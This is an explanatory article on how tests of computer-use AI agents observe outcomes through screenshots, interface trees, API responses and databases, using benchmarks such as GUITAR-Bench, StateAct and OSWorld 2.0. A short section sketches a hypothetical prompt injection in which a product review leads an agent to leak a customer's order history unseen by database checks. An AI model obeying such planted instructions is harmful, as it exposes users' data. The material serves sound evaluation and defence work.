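# Testing AI agents through screenshots, interface structure, API responses and databases

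## What a test of an agent has to observe

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software for a user, through mouse and keyboard, code, or both. It might file an expense report, book a flight or correct a column in a spreadsheet. Researchers and companies test how well an agent does this by giving it tasks in a copy of an application and checking the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule.

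Checking an agent's results means examining the software it has worked on, and a common way to do this is with screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on several platforms, can give an agent screenshots, accessibility trees (the lists of controls that software exposes to screen readers) or both. Its main experiments use only screenshots, because every platform supplies them, while accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. But screenshots can't show whether an agent has misused software that has no screen, such as a payment service that other programs call over a network. Even programs with a graphical interface don't display much of their data.

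### The agent's loop and the test around it

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for using Claude models to operate a desktop, describes how such an agent works. A developer sends the model a request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model replies with actions to perform, such as clicking at specific pixel coordinates, typing text or taking a screenshot. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so software around it, called a harness, carries out the actions in order and sends back the results, usually with a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model answers in text without requesting another action, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same cycle in five steps for its own models.

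An agent's loop normally ends when the model judges that it has finished, and the model can be wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's autonomy verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's own account can establish the agent's success and its important side effects. A side effect is a change that the task did not ask for.

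A test puts a second loop around the agent's own loop. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes all testing as stimulus and observation, meaning that the tester does something to a system and then observes something that depends on it. The paper counts a reset to the starting state as a stimulus and the contents of a database as a possible observation. To test an agent, the tester puts the application into a known starting state, gives the agent the task, lets the agent's loop run to its end, observes the application's resulting state and applies a pass rule. The tester then resets the application and starts the next task.

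Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, matches these parts to software testing terms for τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve retail and airline customers. The system under test is a model plus a fixed control loop. Each task has a reference sequence of tool calls that would satisfy the customer. The pass rule compares the final database with the one those calls would have produced and also requires the agent's messages to contain certain strings, without checking any screen.

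### State, observation and oracle

The state of a piece of software is everything stored or held in memory that determines how it will behave next. A web shop's state includes the rows of its database, the customer's login session, a half-typed form and a queue of unsent emails. An observation is the part of the state that an agent or a tester can see through a given channel. *StateAct* (2026) writes an observation as a function of the state `s`. The screen gives `o_pix = f_render(s)`, the picture drawn from `s`, while a query such as reading a file gives `o_state = g(s)`. Drawing usually loses information, so two different states can produce the same picture.

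Observations also go out of date. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that relevant state may be hidden, delayed or stale: windows change asynchronously, and a call to another program may succeed before its effect is visible.

A state representation is the form in which an observer receives the state. It may be a screenshot, an accessibility tree, files, database tables, the DOM (Document Object Model, the browser's tree of the elements on a web page) or an API response (what a program returns when another program calls it). Testers sometimes choose a representation that gives the agent more information than it would have in real use. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, can give the agent either a browser screenshot or text derived from the accessibility tree, in which every control has a stable identifier. According to the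 paper, real health-record and payer systems typically expose no such identifiers. A score from the text version may therefore overstate how well the agent would perform on those systems.

A state abstraction is a rule that decides which observations count as the same state. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) studies programs that explore websites on their own to find failures. In each cycle, such a program inspects the current page, decides which known state it belongs to, then chooses and performs an action. If the abstraction is too fine, the program repeatedly tests equivalent pages, such as a shop's product pages, which may number ten thousand and differ only in the product. If it is too coarse, the program treats pages that do different things as the same and skips some of them. For instance, a rule that compares only page layout might merge an order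 the customer can still edit with one that has already shipped.

An oracle is the rule that decides whether a test passed. Barr and colleagues define it as a partial function `D` from sequences of stimuli and observations to true or false, which means that it may give no answer for some sequences. They judge it against a hypothetical oracle, `G`, that is always right. `D` is sound if everything it passes should pass (`D(a)` implies `G(a)`), and complete if it passes everything that should pass (`G(a)` implies `D(a)`). An unsound oracle can produce what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, where the tester believes that a program passed although it did something wrong. An incomplete oracle can produce a false alarm, where the tester believes that a program failed although it behaved properly.

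An oracle has access only to observations, not to the state itself, so the choice of channel limits which outcomes it can distinguish. If a good outcome and a bad outcome produce the same observation, the oracle must return the same verdict for both, so unless it abstains, it either passes the bad one or fails the good one. A better rule can't fix this, so the tester has to observe something else as well.

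### Three jobs for observation

A test of an agent uses observations to give the agent its input, to show the tester which situations the run has covered, and to decide whether the agent passed. The test can use a different channel for each purpose, though this is easy to overlook, perhaps because people use the same screen to do their work and to check it.

Whoever builds the harness chooses the model's input. OpenAI's guide describes both the screenshot loop and a harness in which the model writes short scripts to inspect the DOM. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes giving Claude the accessibility tree as text alongside screenshots, and notes that reading a typical page's tree often costs less than reading an image.

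*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents look for defects planted in web applications. The agent receives only screenshots, although the state includes everything in the browser and on the server. The benchmark counts a defect as reached once an element that can trigger it appears on the agent's screen, and defines coverage as the fraction of the interface's elements that ever appear there. An agent can reach a defect in this sense without noticing it, so a coverage figure cannot replace a verdict on whether the agent found the defect.

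The verdict can come from another source, as in *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the automation company UiPath. It has 226 tasks, some on single controls such as date pickers and some in imitations of business software such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday. Each task runs in a container with a small Linux desktop and a browser. One connection to the container carries screen images out and mouse and keyboard input in. Another, the Chrome DevTools Protocol, gives access to the DOM. An agent may work from screenshots alone or also inspect the DOM, but either way it must click by pixel coordinates.

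The imitation applications keep their state in an object named `window.app_state`. Each task has a `test()` function that checks this object or a structured answer that the agent submits, without using the pixels, and returns success or failure with a message. For a leave request in the Workday imitation, the function filters the submitted requests by date and compares the days with the target. When `test()` runs, a marker appears in the DOM, which the harness uses to detect completion. The researchers assessed coverage by classifying the tasks in advance, without observing any runs, using 22 types of control, 27 types of layout and 27 types of action.

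Results are easier to interpret when the agent and the test use separate channels. On the simple tasks, Claude Computer Use 4.0 succeeded 89.0% of the time on a 1024×768 screen and 37.5% of the time on a 4K screen. The same functions scored both runs from the same application state, so the drop reflects how the agent of that time handled a larger image, not a tester misreading smaller text.

The researchers could read `window.app_state` because they wrote the applications, at 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code for each imitation business application plus 100 to 300 lines for a typical task. A tester of the real Workday could not count on finding such an object. The separation is also incomplete, because the connection that shows an agent the DOM also lets it read the completion marker. The sample agent in the paper checks for success at the end of every step. An agent built that way never has to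 work out for itself whether it is done, and given Anthropic's warning, a tester would like to know whether it can.

### One changed address through five channels

In this invented example, a web shop customer has two open orders, 5071 for herself and 5088 as a present for her brother in another town. She asks an agent to change the delivery address on order 5071 to 22 Harbour Street. The agent opens the order page, types the new address and presses Save. The five representations below all show the moment one second later.

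| Channel | What it contains | What the others lack |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Order 5071, "22 Harbour Street", a green "Address saved" banner, a chat window on top of the Undo button | The look of the page, including the fact that the customer cannot get at Undo |
| Accessibility tree node | `textbox "Delivery address" [ref=e14]: 22 Harbour Street` | The role and label that a screen reader announces, with a reference through which an agent can act on the field |
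| DOM fragment | `<input id="f17" value="22 Harbour Street">` `<input type="hidden" name="apply_to" value="all_open">` | A hidden field that asks the shop to change every open order |
| API response | `200 OK {"order": 5071, "saved": true, "carrier_notified": false}` | The parcel company does not yet have the new address |
| Database rows | `5071, 22 Harbour Street` and `5088, 22 Harbour Street` | The brother's present is now going to the wrong town |

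An oracle passes this run if it looks for the new address in the screenshot, reads the text box in the tree, or looks up order 5071 in the database. To catch the mistake, a tester has to compare the whole orders table before and after the task. The hidden field is a clue, but the server might have ignored it, so only the stored rows can confirm the mistake. The rows don't show that the parcel company still has the old address, because this shop queries the company each time and doesn't store the answer. Zhu and Cai point out more generally that a technically successful call can still violate a preference the user never stated.

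If the agent worked from screenshots, it could not see the hidden field, so whether it should fail depends on what the test measures. A tester measuring skill might excuse the error, but one measuring harm should not, because the present goes astray whether or not the agent could see the field.

Each channel is also available only under certain conditions. The example borrows its tree format from Playwright, a browser automation tool. Playwright's *Snapshots* documentation recommends adding screenshots for charts and for pages that draw their own graphics, where the tree describes little. In Anthropic's browser tool, the command that lists network requests is off by default. When switched on, it gives the address, status and timing of each request but not the body of the reply, so it would show `200` and omit `carrier_notified`. Some software offers neither a tree nor a DOM. *StatePortal*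 (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found this in six of the ten applications it tested, and had to reach their state by other means. Channels can also contradict each other about the same control.

### Harm in an unobserved channel

The choice of channel matters more for security, because a tester cannot report harm in a channel the test does not observe. Chen and colleagues point out that in live software, a mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer, whereas in a conversation it would only produce text. An attacker may also plant instructions in the agent's input (prompt injection), and Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers to treat page content as untrusted.

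Suppose the order page in the invented example includes a product review telling any AI agent to send the customer's order history to an outside server, and the agent obeys before it changes the address. The banner is still green and order 5071 still has the right address. Copying data out of the shop need not change any rows in the database, so even a full comparison of the database before and after the task can miss the leak. A record of outgoing network requests would show it, but a tester who did not keep one could mistakenly report that no data left the shop.

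## Testing from screenshots alone: GUITAR-Bench

GUITAR-Bench, published in November 2026, measures how well AI agents can test software using only screenshots. An agent receives one running web application, a budget of 300 actions and a general instruction to explore the interface and report anything wrong. It clicks and types at pixel coordinates and files each problem through a `report` tool that takes a description and a location. Nobody tells it which features to try or what correct behavior looks like. Wang and colleagues chose screenshots to avoid assuming that an application supplies structured data about its pages.

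### How the researchers planted the defects

The benchmark has 20 web applications with 95 defects in total. Ten are open-source projects, including a database diagram editor and several admin dashboards. The other ten imitate commercial products such as Gmail, Notion and GitHub, whose source code the researchers could not edit. Wang, Lu and colleagues built these imitations for *CUA-Gym* (2026) to train computer-use agents. They avoided the real websites because logins, rate limits and changing data prevent researchers from setting, inspecting or resetting a site's state.

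To make the defects realistic, the GUITAR-Bench team collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source projects, keeping only fixes that affected the interface. A language model described a sample of the bugs in general terms and dropped any whose cause was outside the frontend, the part of an application that draws the interface and responds to the user. It then grouped the remaining 861 bugs into 26 patterns, such as a button missing the code that should run when someone clicks it.

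The team next looked for sites, the benchmark's term for places in the source code that could host a new defect. They tagged each candidate site with an identifier that appears in the DOM when the browser draws the corresponding element, and a crawler clicked through each application to find the elements a user could reach. At some of these sites, a model made a small faulty edit in the style of the surrounding code. It also described the correct behavior and the expected symptom, and wrote a script to reproduce the symptom.

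A program ran each script on a clean copy and a defective copy of the application, both starting from the same data. A vision model compared the two screens and accepted the defect only if it could detect the symptom. Human reviewers then checked 103 defects and kept 95. Of these, 39 are display defects, such as a text field too narrow for its contents. The other 56 appear only when the agent does something. For example, clicking one person's name opens a chat with someone else.

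### What the agents found

The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own planning and memory. They also ran six models in a simple harness they wrote, which gives a model its last three screenshots, its own notes and a list of the pages it has visited. Wang and colleagues count a defect as reached "if any trigger site appears on screen" and define coverage as "the fraction of UI sites that ever appear on the agent's screen". Recall is the share of defects the agent reported.

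| Harness and model | Coverage | Reached | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Simple, Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 83.2% | 42.1% |
| Simple, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1% | 82.1% | 27.4% |
| Simple, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.0% | 87.4% | 25.3% |
| Simple, GLM-5.3-Flash | 61.3% | 78.9% | 18.9% |
| Simple, Qwen3.7-Plus | 52.8% | 74.7% | 13.7% |
| Simple, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 58.9% | 71.6% | 6.3% |

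The harness made a large difference to Opus 5.5, but the advantage did not carry over to other models. Switching to Claude Code raised GLM-5.3-Flash's recall by 4.3 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 3.2. These changes may be noise, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored from 15.8% to 27.4% in four runs with the simple harness.

Seeing more of an application did not reliably lead to finding more defects. Gemini covered more sites than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but found slightly fewer defects. Even the best agent, Claude Code with Opus, reached most of the defects it missed. Of those 26 defects, it never reached 5, reached 11 without triggering them, and triggered 10 without recognizing them. In one application, the Create button turns grey once the user types anything into the search box. No model in the simple harness found this defect, and nearly all that reached it never tried the button during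 a search.

Defects were harder still to find when the symptom appeared on a different screen from the action. In an imitation cloud console, for example, a new storage bucket appears correctly in the list, but the dashboard's log shows the wrong name. Claude Code found four of the eight defects of this kind, compared with about three quarters of the rest.

Recall is also a more reliable measure here than the number of false alarms, because a report that matches no planted defect can still be correct. Only 31.2% of Claude Code's reports with Opus matched a planted defect, but 11 of the 20 unmatched reports that the researchers checked described real defects already in the applications.

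### Why reach and coverage need a rendered interface

`S` is the set of sites that count toward coverage, `V` is the set of those sites that have appeared on the agent's screen, and `T` is the set of trigger sites for one defect. Coverage is `|V| / |S|`, and the agent has reached the defect if `T` and `V` share at least one site.

A code location belongs to `S` only if it draws an element a user can reach. A service with no screen has no such locations, so its coverage is `0 / 0`, which is undefined. The researchers' method would also have nowhere to plant a defect, so the share of defects reached would also be `0 / 0`. A tester could plant one by hand, but it would have no trigger site, so it would count as unreached however thoroughly the tester exercised the service. The measure could therefore not distinguish a good test from no test.

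Even for a web page, calculating coverage takes more than screenshots. The agent sees only pixels, but the researchers needed the source code to tag the sites and count them. Someone testing the real Gmail could run the same agents and read their reports, but wouldn't know the total number of sites needed to calculate coverage.

The team also measured recall only on defects with a cause in the frontend and a symptom that a vision model could see. The 72.6% recall on these 95 defects therefore gives no estimate for faults in the server behind the page.

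### One rounding error, with and without a screen

In this invented example, a scooter rental company adds 20% VAT to the price of each ride and rounds the tax to the nearest penny. On a ride costing £12.34, the tax comes to 246.8 pence, which rounds to £2.47. A faulty line of code drops the fraction instead, so the company charges £2.46 in tax.

Suppose the faulty line is in a web page that quotes prices. Now suppose it is instead in a billing job with no interface, which starts at 2 a.m., reads the day's 40,000 rides from a database, writes an invoice for each and stops. If the last digits of the prices are evenly spread, two in five invoices are a penny short, which adds up to £160 a night.

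A program exploring the web page could treat similar screenshots as the same state, but the billing job produces no image to compare. A screenshot of the server's desktop would look the same before the run, halfway through, afterwards, and after an accidental second run that bills everybody twice. The tester has to check the database to tell these states apart, because they differ in the invoices recorded for each ride.

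**Coverage.** On the web page, the tax amount is a site, and it counts as covered once it appears. The job has no sites, so the tester needs another measure, such as the share of the job's code that has run or the kinds of ride it has processed. The kinds of ride matter because the faulty code still produces the correct tax when the fraction it drops is below half a penny, as with a £10.00 ride, where the tax is exactly £2.00. Similarly, an agent that sees only a £10.00 quote on the web page has covered the tax amount without triggering the defect.

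If the quote page stores nothing, reloading it resets the test. To repeat the billing run, the tester has to restore the rides, delete the new invoices and set the date back. If the old invoices remain, the job may skip the rides they cover and finish without writing anything or reporting an error. Taking screenshots doesn't reset the test in either case. GUITAR-Bench's crawler, for example, resets the server and clears the browser's storage before it replays a path. *OS-Omni* also has to control time, so its imitation bank always treats 1 June 2026 as the current day.

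The web page shows the price and the tax together, so an agent could do the multiplication and notice the missing penny, but it might not check. One agent in GUITAR-Bench typed 421 into a defective Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter was working normally. The billing job gives the agent no amounts to check, and its success code shows only that it wrote every invoice, not that the amounts are right. The tester has to recalculate the tax for each ride and compare it with the stored amount.

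To do that, the tester also needs to know the right rounding rule, which may not be in the software. A test that applies the wrong rule can reach the wrong verdict even if it reads the right database row. HMRC's *VATREC12030*, part of the UK tax authority's internal guidance, rounds half a penny or more up and anything less down, but allows other methods that give a fair and reasonable result. HMRC's *VATREC12010* describes a concession that lets businesses round down the VAT on invoices, where the rounding normally affects both the seller's tax and the customer's reclaim. If the scooter company rented to other businesses, £2.46 might be acceptable.

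The tester's own arithmetic can also introduce errors. Binary floating point cannot represent numbers such as 1.1 exactly, and the small differences can accumulate and make equality tests unreliable, according to the documentation for Python's *decimal* module. A checker that uses floating point could flag correct invoices as wrong, or make the same mistake as the job itself.

### The case for screenshots

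For software with an interface, few inputs are easier to get than screenshots. A tester can capture them without the source code, a special build or help from the developer. Images may take more computation to process than text, but they let one agent work on programs that have nothing else in common.

The first release of *OS-Omni* has 300 tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Each operating system has its own way of describing controls to screen readers, but a screenshot is an image on every platform. Twelve of the tasks involve both a desktop computer and an Android phone. The researchers mirror the phone in a window on the desktop, so the agent can control both devices with a mouse and keyboard, without a separate connection to the phone.

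Performance can still differ widely between platforms when an agent works from screenshots on each. Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of the Linux tasks and 18.8% of the iOS tasks, while people completed about 75% of each.

Li, Li and colleagues (April 2026), in *WindowsWorld*, give a related reason for relying on images. They argue that structural data about an interface is often incomplete, or insufficient for visually dense professional software. Their benchmark has 181 tasks in 17 Windows applications, and most tasks involve more than one application. In their tests, structural data evidently gave most of the models some useful information that they weren't getting from the images. Gemini 3 Flash completed 17.1% of tasks from screenshots alone and 20.4% with the accessibility tree added, and three of the other four models also improved. These are older models with low scores, so the size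 of the gain may not carry over to current ones.

Screenshots also reveal defects that leave the database unchanged, such as a menu hidden behind another element or a text field that is too narrow. Of the 95 defects in GUITAR-Bench, 39 are display defects like these, and Claude Code with Opus found 33 of them.

The case for using screenshots alone is much weaker when judging whether an agent finished a task. *OS-Omni* gives its agents only screenshots, but its pass rules check the final files, databases and application records. In one of the most frequent kinds of failure, an edit looks right on screen but the agent hasn't properly saved it. In one run, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice.

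WindowsWorld, which tests agents in software with a full graphical interface, uses a vision model to judge runs from what appears on screen. On a sample of 100 tasks, the model's final verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes passed a step when another window covered the real state, and sometimes failed a step when the agent had reached the right state and then minimized the window.

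### Giving the service a screen

An engineer could reply that any service can be given a screen. The billing job could run in a terminal window, or somebody could build an admin page that lists its invoices, and an agent could then test the job from screenshots.

A terminal displays only what the programmer chose to print. The scooter company's job might print `40000 invoices written, 0 errors`, which is true but doesn't reveal the missing pennies. If it printed every amount, the tester could read the text directly, without the risk of a model misreading a digit in an image. *OS-Omni* can supply terminal output as text for this sort of work, partly because screenshots may not capture all of it, but doesn't use that text in its main experiments.

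An admin page is more promising, but whether the agent can catch the error depends largely on the page's design. If the page lists only the total for each ride, the agent sees £14.80 instead of £14.81 and has no reason to object. If the page shows the tax but recalculates it from the price using the correct rule, it displays £2.47 while the customer's invoice has £2.46. The test then passes because the agent sees the page's correct figure rather than the job's wrong one.

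Coverage of the admin page could now be calculated, since the page has buttons, columns and filters to count. But an agent could see every element on the page in a few minutes, even if the job had never processed a refund or a ride that crossed midnight.

In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) built screens of this kind on a large scale. Their benchmark simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Stripe and Salesforce, which agents use by calling functions. The screens are graphical interfaces for browsing the records and comparing them before and after a task. The evaluation does not use them, but the researchers suggest that agents could work through them in a future version.

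Such a version would still have no nightly jobs to test, because the simulated services leave out timers and triggers. The reminders service, for example, stores reminders but has no background scheduler to act on them. An agent could visit every screen without encountering a fault in scheduled work. That would be a reasonable limit for a benchmark about delegating tasks, but a tester would be wrong to assume that the screens showed the whole of each service.

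The best admin page would show every stored field for every ride and invoice, and an agent could certainly find the rounding error there. But a developer would have to connect that page to the database and decide what it displays, so the method would lose its main advantage, which is that it works without the developers' help. A tester with database access would do better to query the invoices directly. The page is more useful to someone with no other access, such as a customer of an outside billing company, who can at least check the figures it displays.

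## Reading stored files instead of the screen: StateAct on OSWorld 2.0

Like a tester, an agent can skip the screen and work directly with stored data. In StateAct, a harness that Salesforce AI Research published in July 2026, an agent does most of its desktop work by reading and editing files through code. It passes the few jobs that need a mouse to a specialist, and another model checks the saved result before the agent can stop. The researchers ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, where the same model already had a score from working with screenshots.

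### The benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026 by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, has 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a policy document, match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through.

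The agents in the original experiments receive screenshots, but most of the scoring doesn't use the screen. Programs check the final state of the files and of 31 websites, which the researchers host so that they can set and read the contents. A model judges what code can't easily check, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements, and its judgments make up 11.53% of the total score. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The partial score reflects the share of checkpoints an agent satisfies. According to the research group Epoch AI, the binary score counts only the tasks in which every checkpoint passes.

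Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original experiments, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Newer models have since passed it. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort leads the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which supported the project as a research and data partner, with 44.33% binary and 77.67% partial. A second entry for the same model and effort has 31.43% binary and 68.31% partial. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% binary and 77.9% partial, and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% partial. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

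These results are not comparable enough to rank closely. According to Steel.dev, the August release of the benchmark changed both tasks and grading, Anthropic modified them again for the Fable run, and OpenAI used only an offline subset. StateAct's scores of 26.9% and 61.6% are no longer near the top, but the comparison with Opus 4.8 in the screenshot harness is still useful because both runs use the same model.

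### Two workbooks that look alike

*StateAct* is based on an argument about what a picture can show. As before, `s` is the state, `f(s)` is the picture drawn from it, and `g(s)` is the answer to a query. `G(s)` is true if the task has succeeded in state `s`.

The paper's example is a spreadsheet cell, B7, that shows the total of the five cells above it. In one workbook (state `s1`), the cell contains a formula. In the other (state `s2`), somebody has typed the number.

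| | Workbook 1 (`s1`) | Workbook 2 (`s2`) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in B7 | `=SUM(B2:B6)` | `1240` |
| Shown on the screen | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Returned by a query for B7 | `=SUM(B2:B6)` | `1240` |
| Shown after B2 goes up by 10 | 1,250 | 1,240 |

The states `s1` and `s2` differ but produce the same picture, so `f(s1) = f(s2)`. An inverse of `f` would take a picture and return the state that produced it. For this picture it would have to return both `s1` and `s2`, but a function can return only one value. So `f` has no inverse, and no vision model, however good, can reliably tell from this picture alone which state produced it.

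A screenshot is still enough to judge some tasks. If the user only wanted a printout with the right total, for example, either workbook would do.

Suppose instead that the user asked for a total that updates when the entries change. Now `G(s1)` is true and `G(s2)` is false. Suppose also that some rule `H` could work out success from the picture alone, so that `G(s) = H(f(s))` for every state. Like any oracle, it must give identical observations the same verdict:

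`G(s1) = H(f(s1)) = H(f(s2)) = G(s2)`

But one of these verdicts is true and the other false, so `H` cannot exist. A rule like `H` exists exactly when any two states with the same screenshot have the same verdict. Whether a screenshot is good enough therefore depends on the task as well as the software.

A query, like a screenshot, can fail to show the difference between the two sheets. If a tester exports them as CSV files, which contain values but no formulas, the exports are identical. *StateAct* describes its queries as effectively invertible over the part of the state that a task touches. That is right for a query that returns the stored contents of B7, but someone has to know that the formula matters and choose a query that returns it.

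### What an agent can still learn from the screen

The proof concerns a single screenshot, but an agent can take more than one. In most spreadsheet programs, clicking on B7 displays its formula in a bar above the sheet, and the two workbooks then look different. Scrolling can also bring a missing row into view. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a tester who has kept only the final screenshot than to an agent that can still click. Reading the file mainly saves the agent effort, because it can check five hundred formulas with a few lines of Python instead of selecting the cells one by one.

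Some content, such as an unsaved edit, also exists on the screen but not in any file. Steel.dev quotes an OSWorld 2.0 task that asks the agent to open a hotel's booking page and select the Deluxe Suite, then stop before the user enters any personal information. A correct run may leave nothing on disk, because the result is a selection in an open browser tab. The agent could find that selection in the DOM, which *StateAct* counts as state, but not in saved documents.

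*StateAct* divides tasks into three types. A task is state-addressable if code can reach what the user wants changed, such as a formula in a workbook. It is render-only if the goal is to make something look a certain way, such as a chart or a retouched photograph. A hybrid task is mostly state-addressable but has one step that needs the screen, such as dragging an object across a canvas or closing a dialog box that scripts can't control. *StateAct* predicts that direct access to state will help with state-addressable and hybrid tasks but not with render-only ones.

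The evidence for this prediction is thin. As predicted, StateAct's partial score exceeded GPT-5.5's by more on tasks that involve keeping track of many items (16.1 points) than on multimodal editing (7.2 points). But the two systems used different models, and the researchers had no breakdown by task type for Opus 4.8 in the screenshot harness. They also count human-in-the-loop tasks among the most render-only ones, although those tasks test whether an agent stops to ask the user a question, which has little to do with how it sees the computer.

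### How StateAct works

StateAct's main agent has a command line, Python, a file editor and a tool for viewing image files, but no mouse or keyboard. It starts by finding where each application keeps its data, using the model's prior knowledge of mail stores, browser profiles and document formats as well as searches of the disk. If the data is in a database, the agent can query it with an ordinary database tool.

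For the rest, the main agent delegates to subagents, separate runs of a model that start with a short brief and an empty history. One subagent handles websites by running JavaScript, converting the DOM into text and clicking on elements by their names in the page's code, so it too works mostly without pictures. Another, the GUI subagent, takes screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. The main agent may use the GUI subagent only if it finds no file, service or page element to work on, or if the action makes sense only on a screen.

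The main agent rarely called the GUI subagent. The subagent took part in 28 of the 108 tasks, and calls to it made up 1.1% of the main agent's steps. Each call can involve dozens of further steps, and when those are included, the subagent accounts for about 11% of the system's model calls.

Long tasks are also difficult because an agent's history fills up with old details. StateAct summarizes the oldest part of the history and removes its images. It also keeps a checklist outside the history and gives the agent that checklist on every turn.

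When the main agent declares that it has finished, a finish gate checks the result. The gate is a fresh run of a model that receives the user's instruction and can read, but not edit, the machine's files and web pages. It doesn't receive the main agent's history, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident but false account can't sway it. It must find the requested result where it belongs, and may not accept a side file that the agent made for itself. If something is missing, the gate sends the agent back with a description of the problem, up to three times.

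In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's store contained only 8, and the gate rejected the work. An agent that checked its result by opening the copy would have found nothing wrong.

### Scores and costs

With Opus 4.8 in both harnesses, StateAct raised binary success from 20.6% to 26.9% and the partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. It also cut the cost per task from about $72 to about $7.80, and the cost of the whole benchmark from roughly $7,800 to $840.

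The binary gain amounts to about seven more completed tasks out of 108. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the gain. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both harnesses attempted the same tasks, but the gain is still only suggestive.

The saving is much harder to attribute to chance. Most of it must come from the input, presumably because StateAct sends the model far fewer images and much shorter histories. StateAct averaged more model turns per task than the screenshot harness (155 against 103), and the number of tokens the model wrote fell only from 224,000 to 100,000, which is too little to explain most of the saving. The $72 figure comes from the original OSWorld 2.0 experiments, so the two teams may not have counted costs in quite the same way.

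Working without the screen also cost less in a more recent test with stronger models and shorter tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each model tried them once with screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and again with the same instructions and files but with code tools instead of a browser. A program graded the saved files in both cases. The best models scored 98% from screenshots and gained only 2 to 3 points from code. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. On a set of much longer banking tasks, code cut the cost by about 80% for one OpenAI model and 90% for another.

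For these models, then, the main reason to use code for ordinary office work is that it is cheaper. Errors in reading the screen still caused most of the remaining trouble, accounting for between 48% and 100% of the lost points in the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Several of those models lost no points through clicking, typing or saving.

### How much of the gain comes from reading state

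Unlike the screenshot harness, StateAct has subagents, a checklist, a finish gate and direct access to files. It also keeps a shorter history. The researchers removed some of these parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Configuration, all with Opus 4.8 | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the finish gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without the checklist and shortened history | 21.3% | 58.7% |
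| Main agent controls the screen, no GUI subagent | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| Screenshot harness | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The largest drop from removing a single part, 10.3 partial points, came from giving the main agent the mouse and keyboard and blocking the GUI subagent. *StateAct* interprets this drop as the contribution of acting on state, but the change it describes gave the main agent access to the screen without taking away the files. The agent may have done worse because it used the mouse when code would have been better, or because screenshots filled up its history. In either case, the drop wouldn't measure how much an agent loses when it can't read the files at all.

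The drops also add up to 17.3 points, far more than StateAct's 6.8-point gain over the screenshot harness. The parts evidently depend on one another, so nobody can assign each a fixed share of that gain.

The command-line version comes closest to testing file access alone, and it scored 8.9 points below the screenshot harness. It could not operate graphical programs and had no subagents or gate. So reading stored state was not enough to beat screenshots on these tasks. A system that used files by default but could still turn to the screen did better.

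Another experiment suggests that the screen mattered more than its 1.1% share of steps would imply. The researchers replaced the GUI subagent's model with a much weaker one of their own, SFR-CUA, and kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent. The partial score on OSWorld 2.0 fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. If the change had affected only the original 28 tasks, their scores would have had to fall by about 71 points on average. That seems too much, so perhaps the main agent called the weaker subagent on more tasks, or scores vary a good deal between runs. The same swap made little difference on four other benchmarks.

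An agent in the screenshot harness can also read files by opening a terminal on the desktop, typing a command and reading the output in the next screenshot. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, service calls and file operations, and Opus 4.7 about 37%. A small change to the harness, letting Opus 4.8 perform several actions per turn instead of one, raised the model's partial score by 5.5 points, almost as much as the whole gain from StateAct.

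*StateAct* argues that reading state should help more on longer tasks, because small misreadings accumulate. An agent that misreads one value in a hundred, for instance, has about a 13% chance of reading 200 values without an error. As support, the paper cites results on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the original benchmark announced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Its tasks are short, and StateAct's binary score of 78.4% was close to the reference harness's 77.3%.

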